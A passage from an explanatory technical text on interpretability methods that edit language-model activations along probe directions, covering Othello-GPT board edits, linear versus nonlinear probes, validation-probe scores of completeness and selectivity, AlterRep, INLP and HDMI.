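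Edits made with dropout probes did change the question-answering model's answers. When dropout hid 40% of the numbers during the probe's training, edits towards the two parses moved the answers apart much more clearly than edits with standard probes did. Edits with depth probes now changed behaviour too, both in this model and in the original BERT, which weakens the earlier conclusion that BERT uses only a distance-based representation. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for the telescope questions than for sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall".

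The original null result seems to have come partly from training the probes too little. Even without dropout, distance probes trained for up to 100 passes through the data had a small effect on the question-answering model, and those trained for the 30 passes used in 2021 had a smaller one. However, accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a probe, because dropout made the probes worse at predicting parse trees but better at changing the model's behaviour.

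The follow-up also used the probes to correct the model's mistakes. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the singular verb "was" shows that the cabinet was green. When Tucker and colleagues edited layer 4 towards the correct parse in 288 questions of this kind, the model's answers improved. As in the LSTM experiment, the researchers supplied the correct structure.

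Two further models, both BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, still showed no effect. No edit shifted their predictions by more than one percentage point. This may mean that they don't use syntax for the task, as the researchers suggest. But both models answered "yes" to every sentence pair in the main test, and a model that is already certain may be hard to move. A further test gave stronger evidence that syntax isn't used, because edits towards the correct parse failed to help a model that was right only half the time. They also failed to help a model that was right 99% of the time, but that model had almost no room to improve.

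### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

These experiments are hard to score in language because nobody can say exactly how much a new parse should change each word's probability. They are easier to score in a board game such as Othello, where the rules determine which moves become legal or illegal when a researcher changes one disc. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

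Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, without the board or the rules, and its training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, they retrained it without any game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was then 0.02%.

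They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4% at every layer, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer. The same nonlinear probes had error rates above 25% on a network with random weights, so training had evidently encoded the board in the activations in a form that the probes could decode. Without this comparison, the low error rate could have meant that the probes were computing the board from traces of the moves.

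To change one square, Li and colleagues ran gradient descent on the activation x at the latest move:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the cross-entropy loss between the probe's output and the desired board, and α is the step size. They edited the activation at a chosen layer, let the network compute the next layer, edited that layer's activation using its own probe, and repeated this through the last layer.

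The edit has to be repeated because attention at each layer brings in information from earlier moves, whose activations still encode the original board. In one example, the disc on square C4 was flipped at the fifth layer, but a probe's output at the next layer showed the original colour again. The change held after further edits. Editing five layers, starting at layer 4, worked best. Earlier layers don't yet encode the board reliably, and an edit near the end leaves too little computation for the new board to affect the move.

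*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing a single layer also had some effect. It compares the activation to scratch paper on which several layers write parts of the board and others read them. One layer may then be enough to read the board, but changing how the network uses it may require editing several layers.

Li and colleagues scored each edit by comparing the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move in the top N and each legal move missing from it. Without any edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12. Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the 1,000 test cases had no errors.

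A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The edits reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.59 to 0.06, whereas edits that only fooled the probe would have left it near 2.6. No training game could have contained these positions, so the network can't have relied on memorised continuations. Its later layers must apply something close to the rules of Othello to whatever board the activation encodes. This is much stronger evidence than a change of verb, where there are only two options and many kinds of disturbance could cause a switch.

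The procedure might also change squares it was meant to leave alone. Li and colleagues added a penalty for this to the loss, but it didn't clearly help. Across different penalty strengths, the average number of errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, compared with 0.22 without a penalty in the same series of tests.

They also used the edits to explain individual moves. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of a given move fell, then coloured the board by these differences to make a "latent saliency map". For the network trained on random games, the highlighted squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For a second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games between human players, many other squares mattered too, which fits the more complex considerations behind expert play.

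A square that has little effect in these maps may still contribute to the network's prediction. If a move traps discs along two lines, it stays legal when one line is broken, so neither line may appear important when the researcher changes one square at a time.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Because linear probes performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the labels were the problem. Instead of labelling each disc black or white, they labelled it "mine" or "yours", according to whether it belonged to the player about to move. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0% to up to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% reached by the nonlinear probe with black and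 white labels.

An example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose one direction in the activation has the value +1 when a square holds a disc of the player to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. The value +1 then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. Over a whole game the two cases roughly cancel, so this direction is almost useless to a linear probe trained to tell black from white. Adding a second direction for whose turn it is doesn't help, because the colour depends on the product of the two values and a linear probe can only add them. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

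*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) confirms the difference by comparing the probes with a baseline that predicts from where players put their discs, ignoring flips. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74.5%, below the baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6% and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

Once the right direction is the same for every activation, gradient descent is unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's weight vector for the desired state of a square, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activation at each layer:

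x′ = x + αw

This is the linear case of the gradient-based intervention, and also a simple form of activation steering. Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of test as Li and colleagues, and added cases in which they removed a disc from the board. The average numbers of errors were:

| Change to a square | No edit | Gradient steps on a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
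| Change the disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The original intervention worked even though its labels did not match how the network encodes the information. Presumably the nonlinear probe had learned to account for whose turn it was, so its gradient pointed in roughly the right direction on each move. A successful edit therefore supports the claim that the network uses the information, but it doesn't show that the researcher has described the encoding correctly. Nanda and colleagues' simpler edit is better evidence about the encoding because it is less flexible, and so less likely to find a direction that works for some other reason.

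They still had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may use information left over from earlier ones, or that the network may partly repair its computation after an edit.

The network also uses more than the board to choose moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right set of legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. This happened more often towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough. Edits still worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use the board alongside some other method.

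Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found the "mine" and "yours" encoding. They edited one layer at a time, using a learned map from the desired board back to an activation. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move, although probes were about 99.5% accurate there. By that stage the network has probably already used the board to choose its moves.

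A single-layer network showed even more clearly that changing a probe's answer need not change the model's behaviour. It played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from its activations, but editing the activations to change that board did not change its moves. The probe results alone would have suggested that this network uses a representation of the board to choose its moves, as the larger ones do. The edits did change the moves of networks with four layers.

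Later studies have reused vector addition in other settings. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) applies it to a chess model, using directions for the piece on each square and for player skill. *MetaOthello* (2026) applies it to networks trained on several variants of Othello, with the caveat that editing all eight layers at once may be more than necessary.

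Othello-GPT is a favourable case, though, because its training games consisted of random legal moves, so the board contains everything needed to predict the next one. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on the version trained on championship games. That network may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones also makes most of its games invalid. The close match between board and behaviour in the random-game network may therefore not hold for models trained on less tidy data.

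### Measuring which word relations BERT relies on

The experiments so far test whether a model uses a property that it should use. Davies and colleagues also tested whether it relies on properties that should make no difference. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained differently, on 14 word relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. One is "IsA", as in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", where the answer is "device". Others include "PartOf", "MadeOf", "UsedFor" and "CapableOf".

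For each relation, they trained a nonlinear probe to detect whether a candidate word was the right answer for the gap. They then used FGSM to change each coordinate of the activation by at most 0.1, so that the probe no longer detected the relation. They edited only the last layer, so no later layer could undo the change or restore the relation from another word, as happened in Othello-GPT.

Davies and colleagues define a model's competence at a task by how its predictions respond to all 14 edits. A fully competent model should change its answers completely when the edit targets the relation that the task depends on. It should keep all its answers when the edit targets any of the other 13. The score for one task is

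C = (1/14) × (share of answers changed by the relevant edit + sum of the shares kept under the 13 others)

The shares were computed from the model's top answers, using lists of one to ten words, and averaged over ten probes trained from different starting weights.

BERT's average competence was 0.381 and RoBERTa's was 0.334, although their accuracy was nearly identical, at 30.99% and 30.94%. BERT had higher competence on 12 of the 14 tasks. On the two where RoBERTa had higher competence, it was also substantially more accurate. Across tasks, the differences between the models in competence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.508 (p = 0.064), so the relationship is plausible but not significant at the usual threshold.

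Davies and colleagues compare these scores with 0.071, the score of a hypothetical model that changes all its answers after every edit. They take both models' much higher scores as a sign that the models distinguish relevant from irrelevant relations. But this baseline is very easy to beat, because the score mostly measures how little a model reacts to the 13 edits that target irrelevant relations. A model that never reacted to any edit would be right in 13 cases out of 14 and score 0.929, far more than BERT, with no sign that it used the relevant relation.

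Under the formula, a score of 0.381 also means that BERT kept, on average, between 33% and 41% of its top answers when the edit targeted an irrelevant relation, regardless of how many it kept when the edit targeted the relevant one. Most of its answers therefore changed when they should have stayed the same.

Davies and colleagues interpret this as partial competence, with some reliance on misleading associations between words. They suggest that this could explain why both models often give different answers when someone rephrases a question or replaces a singular noun with a plural. That may be right, but the edits could also have damaged information that the probes were not targeting. Davies and colleagues also acknowledge that the relations aren't independent. Knowing that a tree has leaves helps to determine whether it is a plant, so an edit to "HasA" might reasonably affect an answer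 about "IsA".

Random changes of the same size would help to separate these explanations. If they altered as many of BERT's answers as the edits for irrelevant relations did, the low score would mainly reflect fragile activations. If they altered far fewer, it would be more likely that BERT draws on the other relations. It would also help to report the response to the relevant edit separately from the other 13, because the combined score can't show whether BERT's answers depend on the right relation.

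## How completely, and how selectively, do these perturbations change a property?

In BERT's last layer, gradient attacks changed the subject's grammatical number fairly thoroughly but also badly damaged the representation of a neighbouring noun. The same attacks were more selective in BERT's earlier layers and in several other language models.

These results come from Canby and colleagues, who used extra probes to check what an edit did to an activation.

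### Why the attacked probe can't check its own perturbation

A gradient attack searches for an activation that makes one probe output "plural". A successful attack may have made the activation represent a plural subject, or it may only have exploited a quirk of the probe's weights, and the probe's output is "plural" in both cases. In the toy case with weights (3, 4, 0), the output suggests the edit fully succeeded, although the verb stays the same. The probe also has no output for other properties, so it can't reveal side effects.

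A validation probe is a second probe that is trained on separate data and not used to compute the perturbation. If a perturbation only exploits accidents of the first probe's training, it is less likely to change the validation probe's prediction. A researcher needs one validation probe for the targeted property and one for each property that the perturbation should not change.

In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the edit should change the encoded grammatical number of "boy" and preserve that of "keys". Canby and colleagues took more than a million such sentences from Wikipedia and used 40% to train the probes they attacked, 40% to train the validation probes and 20% to test the edits. Only about 50,000 of the 305,000 test sentences had a noun like "keys" just before the gap, so they measured side effects only on those.

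The subject's grammatical number was correlated with that of the nearby noun. In the test set, the subject was singular in about 76% of sentences where the nearby noun was singular, but in only about 56% of those where it was plural. A validation probe trained on data with this correlation might partly rely on the wrong noun's number, so Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on a subset in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the data for the attacked probes because researchers often can't remove it in practice.

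### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

All three scores use total variation distance (TV) to compare probabilities before and after an edit. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output is to the intended one. After an edit towards "plural", the ideal output gives "plural" a probability of 1. The distance from this ideal is 1 minus the actual probability of "plural", so the formula simplifies to

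C = 1 − TV(actual, ideal) = p(plural | h′)

where p is the validation probe's posterior and h′ is the edited activation.

Some methods are designed to erase a property instead of changing it. For these methods, the ideal output gives each of the k classes equal probability, and the formula becomes C = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × TV(actual, ideal). With two classes, this is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the probe's probability for one of the classes. C is 1 when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

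Selectivity measures how little the edit changed the output of the validation probe for the other property:

S = 1 − TV(after, before) / m

Here m is the largest distance from the original output that any edit could have produced. With two classes, m equals the larger of the two original probabilities.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, after averaging each over the test sentences:

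R = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose an edit to the example sentence raises the probability that "boy" is plural from 0.01 to 0.90, so completeness is 0.90. The same edit lowers the probability that "keys" is plural from 0.80 to 0.60. The distance is 0.20 and m is 0.80, so selectivity is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. Reliability is then 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / 1.65, or about 0.82.

An edit that changed nothing would have perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0.01. The ordinary average of these two scores is 0.51, but their harmonic mean is 0.02.

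### AlterRep and INLP

Canby and colleagues compared the gradient attacks with methods built on linear classifiers. One of these is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which erases a property in repeated rounds. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then removes from every activation the component along the classifier's weight vector. The next classifier has to find the property in what remains. After several rounds there is a set of perpendicular directions w₁, w₂ and so on, each scaled to length 1, and any activation splits into two parts:

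h = h_N + Σ (wᵢ · h)wᵢ

The sum is the part the classifiers used. INLP deletes it and keeps h_N, the projection onto the null space, where linear classifiers can no longer predict the property well.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned this into a method for changing a property, called AlterRep. It keeps h_N but gives every component in the sum the sign that corresponds to the desired class:

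h′ = h_N ± α Σ |wᵢ · h|wᵢ

The sign is plus for one class and minus for the other, and α sets the strength. If h = (2, 3, 1) and the only direction is the first coordinate, INLP produces (0, 3, 1). AlterRep with α = 1 produces (−2, 3, 1), the mirror image of h across the boundary.

The number of rounds affects both completeness and selectivity. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions. If they had used 768, one for each dimension of BERT-base's activations, the "property" part would have been the whole activation. They also chose their data to protect selectivity. They wanted to change whether BERT treated a word as inside a relative clause, then see which verb form it preferred, so they used only past-tense verbs in their training sentences. Singular and plural forms mostly look the same in the past tense, so the classifiers were unlikely to pick up information about verb agreement.

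### Results in BERT's last layer

As Canby and colleagues increased the setting that controls each method's strength, completeness generally rose and selectivity fell. The table shows each method's results in BERT's last layer at the setting with the highest reliability. RLACE, another linear erasure method, finds the directions to delete by optimising them against a classifier.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
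|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient attacks' selectivity of 0.40 is very low. Selectivity would be at least 0.5 even if an edit made the validation probe assign equal probability to singular and plural for the nearby noun in every sentence. The attacks therefore probably flipped the noun's number in many sentences, as well as the subject's.

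The correlation in the attacked probes' training data may have contributed, but AlterRep's selectivity was 0.72 even though its classifiers had the same problem. The shape of the perturbation is another likely cause. The gradient attacks cap the change to each coordinate, so they also change coordinates that hardly matter to the probe, whereas AlterRep changes only a few directions. Repeating the test with a cap on straight-line distance would be useful, because the present comparison varies both the probe and the shape of the perturbation.

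FGSM and INLP have fairly similar reliability, but that single score doesn't show that an experimenter should worry about different errors with each. FGSM has low selectivity, so if an edit changes the verb, the cause may be that it also altered information about the nearby noun. With INLP, an edit may leave the verb unchanged because completeness is low and BERT still has the information the edit was meant to remove.

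INLP's low completeness also has more than one possible explanation. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so the validation probes never saw anything like an erased activation during training. An activation changed from "boy" to "boys" at least corresponds to a real sentence. INLP itself may also be partly at fault. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way.

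Canby and colleagues then passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer. At most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form in almost every sentence. The gradient attacks could do this only when ε was above 0.112, where they were even less selective.

These numbers make it more plausible that side effects, and not only BERT's reliance on irrelevant relations, lowered BERT's competence score from Davies and colleagues. A very similar attack on the same layer badly disturbed a property that it did not target. However, their FGSM edits targeted word relations instead of grammatical number, so the selectivity may have been different.

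### Earlier layers and other models

In BERT, all three gradient attacks were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD achieved their best balance of completeness and selectivity in layer 4.

Canby and colleagues suggested that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in the earlier layers and more linearly near the end. Activations in an early layer still pass through many nonlinear steps, so the network doesn't have to store a property along a single direction there. But the output layer computes each word's logit as a weighted sum of the last activation's components, so the difference between "lock" and "locks" has to be linearly available by then. If so, attacks on a nonlinear probe find structure in the early layers that linear methods miss, but cause needless damage in the last layers, where a linear edit would have been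 enough.

The December 2025 version of Canby and colleagues' paper adds GPT-2 and three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all of which predict the next word from the text before it. In the last layers of these models, however, the gradient attacks had reliability scores of 0.92 to 0.98, so completeness and selectivity must both have been at least 0.85. Gradient attacks were more reliable than the linear methods everywhere except in the last three layers of BERT.

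These models also compute word logits as weighted sums of the last activation, but that was not enough to put AlterRep's linear edits ahead in the last layer. Canby and colleagues so treat nonlinear encoding as a conjecture that not all of their results support. A simpler possibility is that a flexible probe predicts number more accurately in some layers and therefore has a more useful gradient there, however the network itself encodes number.

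High reliability in an early layer also doesn't guarantee an effect on the output, because later layers may undo the edit, as they did in Othello-GPT. The validation probes are applied at the edited layer, right after the edit, so testing whether an early edit lasts requires applying validation probes to later layers as well.

### What further probes can miss

Validation probes have some of the same weaknesses as the probes they check. Both are trained on the same labels and the same kind of sentences, so they may rely on the same correlates of the property. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images made for one classifier often fool another trained on different data. If activation perturbations transfer similarly between probes, an edit could have high completeness without changing anything the language model uses.

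Canby and colleagues reduced one version of this risk by using both linear and nonlinear validation probes. The methods ranked much the same with both, so it is unlikely that the gradient attacks did well only because the validation probes resembled the attacked ones.

The main results use the most accurate validation probe for each property, but accuracy may be a poor criterion for this purpose. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example. Let T be 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, and let N be another property that is also 0 or 1. Probes with scores T and T + 0.5N both place every positive example above every negative one, so they are equally good classifiers. But when only N changes, the second probe's score moves by half the distance between the classes.

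Klein found similar differences in real probes. Some were trained to predict whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then used versions of the reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. With activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, this rewriting moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between positive and negative service, depending on the probe, even though the probes were statistically equivalent at predicting service. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions.

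When Klein trained the probes on data without the correlation, the net effect fell below 8% for the best probes in the biographies and in a set of product reviews. This supports the decision to train the validation probes for BERT on sentences where the two nouns' numbers were independent. Such training may not always be enough. In the restaurant reviews, some of the best Qwen probes still moved by up to 28%, apparently because the model's directions for service and food overlap.

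Klein also tested an easy remedy: choosing probes by how well they perform when the two properties disagree. For subject number, this would mean checking validation probes on phrases like "The boy with the keys". In Klein's experiments, whenever the usual method chose a probe that was sensitive to the other property, this method chose a less sensitive one, with little loss of accuracy. However, Klein studied only linear probes, and most of Canby and colleagues' results come from nonlinear validation probes.

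A selectivity score also covers only the properties that researchers measure. An edit with a selectivity of 1 for the grammatical number of "keys" could have changed the sentence's tense or topic without affecting the score.

### Following the model's own output instead of a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, propose computing the perturbation without a probe. Their method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), uses the gradient of the language model's own preference between two words. To change "singular" to "plural" in the example sentence, it raises the logit of "lock" relative to the logit of "locks":

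m(h) = z_lock − z_locks

This difference is called the margin, and the model ranks "lock" higher when the margin is positive. HDMI repeatedly adds the margin's gradient, multiplied by a step size, to the activation. This doesn't require training a probe for each property, and the direction can't depend on features that don't affect the model's output. The gradient has a simple form at the last layer, but at earlier layers it has to be computed through the rest of the network.

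There, the logit of word i is z_i = w_i · h + b_i, where w_i is the word's row in the model's output matrix. Let t be the target word, s the word the model originally preferred, and d = w_t − w_s. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues prove that among all changes δ to h of length at most ε, δ = εd/‖d‖ increases the margin z_t − z_s the most, by ε‖d‖. Choosing δ to maximize the target's logit alone changes the margin by ε‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and w_t.

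The proof takes three steps:

1. Adding δ changes the logit of word i by w_i · δ. The margin therefore changes by w_t · δ − w_s · δ = d · δ.
2. As with a linear probe's weights, the product d · δ is largest when δ points along d and has the full length ε. This gives δ = εd/‖d‖ and an increase of ε‖d‖.
3. For the same reason, the change that raises w_t · δ most is εw_t/‖w_t‖. Its effect on the margin is εd · w_t/‖w_t‖, which equals ε‖d‖ cos θ by the definition of the angle.

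For example, let w_t = (3, 4) and w_s = (3, 0), so d = (0, 4). A step of length 1 along d raises the target's logit by 4 and leaves the other logit unchanged, so the margin grows by 4. A step of length 1 along w_t raises the target's logit by 5 but also raises the other logit by 1.8, so the margin grows by only 3.2.

Optimizing only the target's logit can reduce its margin over the original word. If w_s = 2w_t, every step along w_t raises the original word's logit twice as much as the target's. For w_t = (3, 4), a step of length 1 raises the original word's logit by 10 and the target's by 5, so the margin falls by 5.

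The last layer's output matrix in effect contains a linear classifier for each pair of words. The theorem gives the most efficient way to change the model's choice between two words. Whether that change also alters a validation probe's prediction of the subject's number has to be tested.

### HDMI compared with probe gradients

Khorasani and colleagues used the scores described above on two models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. On the same collection of Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used, they report the following:

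| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The PGD scores for Pythia are uncertain. The paper's main table has the values above, but an appendix table lists 0.54, 0.41 and 0.47. Those match the PGD scores for Llama to four decimal places, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

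An ablation on Llama supports using the margin. When HDMI raised only the target word's logit, reliability fell from 0.87 to 0.78. Almost all of the loss was in completeness, which fell from 0.94 to 0.74. The theorem suggests this result, although it compares changes of equal length and the experiment apparently didn't equalise their lengths.

HDMI was less dominant on CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that each test one grammatical phenomenon. It was best or tied for best in most of the tests, but on one Llama test, of sentences where a phrase has moved out of its usual position, its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM and 0.95 for PGD.

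Selectivity is also hard to interpret on this collection. The edits were supposed to preserve the type of the most recent preposition, but a sentence such as "John walked because" has no preposition, so a probe can learn to answer "none" every time. In several tests every method had a selectivity of exactly 1, perhaps only because the property never varied.

### Is the comparison fair to probe gradients?

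The FGSM and PGD scores in this comparison are suspiciously low. Canby and colleagues found reliability scores of 0.92 to 0.95 for gradient attacks in the last layer of larger Pythia models, whereas Khorasani and colleagues report about 0.61 for Pythia-70M. The smaller model may explain some of the gap. But Canby and colleagues also tried 29 limits on the size of the change, while Khorasani and colleagues list only 0.5, 1 and 10, which makes it easy to miss the best limit. Khorasani and colleagues also note that for some tasks on Pythia-70M, the attacked probe was initially only about 70% accurate, which made the edits unstable until they trained it on more data.

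The methods also differed in how far they could move an activation. FGSM and PGD could change each coordinate only up to a limit, whereas HDMI took 30 steps with no limit on total distance. Comparing selectivity at equal completeness, or completeness at equal distance, would separate how good a method's direction is from how far it moves the activation.

The choice of layer matters too. Khorasani and colleagues edited the last layer unless they stated otherwise. Canby and colleagues found probe gradients much less reliable than AlterRep at that layer in BERT, but not in GPT-2 or the larger Pythia models. The layer alone therefore can't explain the low scores, but it limits what we can conclude from HDMI's success.

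At the last layer, the gradient of the margin is d = w_t − w_s for every sentence. HDMI therefore adds the same vector to the activation whenever the word pair is "locks" and "lock". With the listed settings, 30 steps of size 1, that vector is 30d, and it raises the margin by exactly 30‖d‖². This is activation steering with a vector taken from the output matrix. The vector contains no information about how the model computed that "boy" is the subject and is singular, because that happened in earlier layers.

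The validation probe doesn't fill this gap, because it could be detecting the verb form the model is about to produce instead of the subject's number. The model uses the last activation to predict the next word, and in the training sentences the correct verb form matches the subject's number. If the probe is detecting the verb form, adding the difference between "lock" and "locks" would change its prediction even if the edit left every trace of the subject itself unchanged, so a high completeness score doesn't show that the edit changed the subject's number.

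When a researcher edits an activation along a probe's gradient and the verb changes, that change is evidence because the researcher did not use the verb to compute the edit. HDMI does use the verb to compute the edit, so a new verb is expected. Khorasani and colleagues therefore evaluate HDMI only with validation probes. Their results show that an edit that changes the verb can also change the grammatical number a probe predicts, with moderate side effects.

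In one of their text-editing examples, the change was only local. Khorasani and colleagues extended HDMI so that a desired word could influence the activations at earlier positions, then asked Llama to replace "his" with "her" in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag. Llama wrote "the boy with the red shirt took her own bag", followed by a sentence beginning with "She". They acknowledge that the change didn't reach the subject, but take "She" as a sign that the activation now encoded a different gender. However, "She" is also a natural continuation of a text that already contains "her", so it may be weak evidence of what the edit did to the activation.

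HDMI would be more informative at earlier layers, where its gradient passes through the rest of the network and generally differs from one sentence to the next. The gradient therefore reflects how the model would use the activation in that context. A researcher could compute a probe's gradient at the same layer, scale the HDMI and probe perturbations to the same length, and compare their effects on the verb and on validation probes for both nouns.

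## Why can a probe's steepest direction differ from the one the model uses?

A probe learns whichever weights best separate its classes. Its steepest direction can therefore include coordinates that only help to cancel noise, or a property that tends to occur with the one being probed. If the activations hold more than one copy of the information, the direction can also miss the copy that the model relies on.

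The mismatch can be large. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared a linear probe with the model it was applied to, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which splits each activation into a sum of many learned directions, called features, with only a few active at once. The features closest to the probe's weights overlapped by only about 12% with those ranked highest for the model. Removing features shared by the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only features did affect the probe's output.

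### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose an activation has two numbers:

h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n

Here y is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and n is noise that is independent of y. On its own, h₂ carries no information about the subject, but a probe can use it to remove the noise from h₁, because h₁ − h₂ = y. The weights (1, −1) classify every example correctly, so the best probe gives h₂ as much weight as h₁.

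If the subject changed from singular to plural while the noise stayed the same, h₁ would rise by 2 and h₂ would not change, so the difference between the class means is (2, 0). The probe's gradient instead points along (1, −1). Adding this vector to a singular activation raises the score from −1 to +1, the normal value for a plural, with a step of length 1.41. The step along the class-mean difference has length 2.

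But if the later layers read only h₁, they receive an increase of 1, which is half the full change. The edit also lowers h₂ by 1, so the activation now matches that of a plural sentence in which n is lower by 1. If n is noise for the probe but the model uses it to track something else, such as tense, the edit disturbs that too.

If the later layers compute h₁ − h₂, as the probe does, the gradient step changes that value by the full amount. Adding (2, 0) produces the full change in both cases. In general, adding the difference between the class means changes any weighted sum of the coordinates that the later layers compute by that sum's average difference between the classes. A step along the probe's gradient doesn't guarantee this.

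Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so someone who read its weights as a map of the brain would place the signal at both sensors. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

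They therefore distinguish the weight vector w, which extracts a signal, from the activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each coordinate. For a single linear probe, the pattern is proportional to

a = Cov(h)w

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the activations over the whole dataset. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example, if the classes are equally common and n has variance s², the rows of Cov(h) are (1 + s², s²) and (s², s²). Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is the direction of the mean difference.

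The weights can be misleading even when the noise doesn't cancel perfectly. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ by 3 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, but the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. Its score correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone and 0.04 for the second. A gradient step on this classifier would mostly change the second coordinate, whose mean is the same in both classes.

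For the probe derived from normal distributions, multiplying w by V, the covariance within each class, gives the mean difference. The pattern has the same direction, as Sadeghi and Becker note. If π is the share of positive examples, the overall covariance is

Cov(h) = V + π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ

Multiplying the second term by w only adds a multiple of μ₊ − μ₋. The weights point along μ₊ − μ₋ if activations vary equally in every direction within each class, a condition that *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also states.

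This helps explain why Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were. But they matched the directions' side effects only on neutral sentences, so some directions may still have done more damage than others on the task itself.

### How stable is a probe's direction?

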